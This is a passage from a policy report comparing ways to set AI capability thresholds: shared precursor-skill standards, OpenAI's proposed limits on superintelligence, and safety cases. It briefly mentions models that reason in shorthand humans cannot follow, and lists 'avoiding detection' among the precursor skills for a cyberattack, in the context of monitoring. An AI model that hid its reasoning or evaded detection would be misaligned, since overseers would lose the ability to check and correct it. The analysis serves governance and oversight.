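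The company could remove most of these disagreements by writing a page of rules before the test. The rules would specify which protections make a system hardened, what help staff may give, how many attempts to make, how to treat refusals, and whether the company acts on the estimate or on the upper end of the interval. "Sufficiently minimise" is harder to define in advance because it depends on how much harm is acceptable.

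### Proposals for shared thresholds

Shared thresholds could make different companies' results comparable and reduce the competitive disadvantage of being careful. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring of its most capable models adds about 20% to the computing power they need. A rival that avoids such monitoring by setting a higher threshold can train more for the same money.

Pistillo, who works for the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, suggests that standards bodies agree on a list of precursory capabilities, the simpler skills a model must have before it can do something dangerous. For a cyberattack, these might include finding a flaw in a program, writing an exploit for it and avoiding detection. Developers could agree on a first version through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and ISO, IEC or national bodies could turn it into a standard. Companies would then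 cite the standard in their policies instead of writing their own vague thresholds. For example, Pistillo says observers could reasonably disagree about what "meaningfully improved assistance" means in an early OpenAI framework.

Smaller skills are easier to test, and if a skill is necessary for a particular harm, a model without it cannot cause that harm. This could help a company that is struggling to show that its model has not reached a threshold. If a model cannot find flaws, nobody has to argue about whether it finds them "reliably". Having every skill on the list does not necessarily make a model dangerous, because it may fail to combine them. If it succeeds at each of three steps 80% of the time, and the steps are independent, it completes all three only about half the time.

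The proposal has also become harder to use since Pistillo published it in January 2025. Astra already scores 100% on a test of writing exploits for known flaws, which is a plausible precursor to writing them for unknown ones. A list of precursors gives early warning only while models lack some of them. The standard would therefore need frequent revision, and a committee would still have to decide what score counts as having a skill.

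On 30 November, OpenAI followed its September call for common measurements with a more specific plan. It wants AI companies to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the plan's two principles: the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a company would have to show that it has enough safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI would set the first threshold according to how well humans can still follow a model's behaviour.

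The proposal combines two measures that may not change together. OpenAI would track capability with perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. But two models could have the same perplexity while one reasons in plain English and the other in a shorthand nobody can follow. A limit on perplexity would treat both models the same, while a limit based on monitoring would stop only the second. Perplexity is also an awkward measure of ability "relative to people", because language models already predict text better than people do.

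OpenAI does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on online learning, called OpenAI's post a fancy way of saying there are no limits. This is a little harsh, since having to demonstrate safeguards at each step would be a real constraint on a company. But without a figure or an independent judge, each company could decide for itself that it had met the condition.

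A third approach would use safety cases instead of a fixed threshold. A company would write a structured argument, with evidence, that a particular model is safe enough, and reviewers would decide whether it was convincing. Pistillo recommends combining safety cases with thresholds. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says structured safety documents should be required before the company continues a certain kind of large training run. It describes full safety cases as an aspiration, because AI is harder to predict than aircraft or nuclear plants.

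Safety cases can account for details that a single number misses, such as who will have access to a model. But Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Reviewers would have to rely on unprincipled judgements under pressure to let development continue, and an industry standard for such cases would be hard to write. Westover also compares waiting for evidence of danger to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. A threshold has the same weakness if it is too close to the danger, but a committee can set it lower and apply it before anybody has invested in a particular model.

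### How to choose between them

No test can show whether a 1-in-10,000 chance of 50 deaths is acceptable. That is a political judgement, so the law or a body that answers to the public should set the figure. SB 53 does part of this by defining the size of the harm, but it doesn't set an acceptable probability. Evidence is more useful for deciding who should write the capability thresholds.

Pistillo quotes a good test suggested by the UK government: several observers with the same information should agree on whether a model has reached a threshold. The AI Office could apply this test now, using its power to demand documents. It could give ten qualified assessors the complete evidence on one model and ask them to apply each developer's threshold for cyberattacks, without seeing what the model's developer concluded. If nine of the ten agreed under every threshold, the current wording would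 be clear enough. If they split five to five, developers would need to define their terms. If the majority answer changed from one threshold to another, the case for a shared threshold would be stronger.

The assessors could then repeat the exercise with a list of precursory capabilities. If they agreed more often, standards bodies would have a reason to start work on the list. The AI Office should include some models whose abilities independent experts have already established, because assessors can all apply a threshold the same way even if it is set in the wrong place.

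Where thresholds belong also depends on how long they last. Anthropic added or changed thresholds in March 2025, rewrote its whole policy in February 2026, and clarified or revised thresholds again in April and May. If other developers make changes this often, a standard that takes three years to write would be out of date on publication, and capability thresholds should stay in documents that their owners can change quickly. But if most of the changes only corrected unclear wording, a committee could learn from them and write a threshold that lasts longer.
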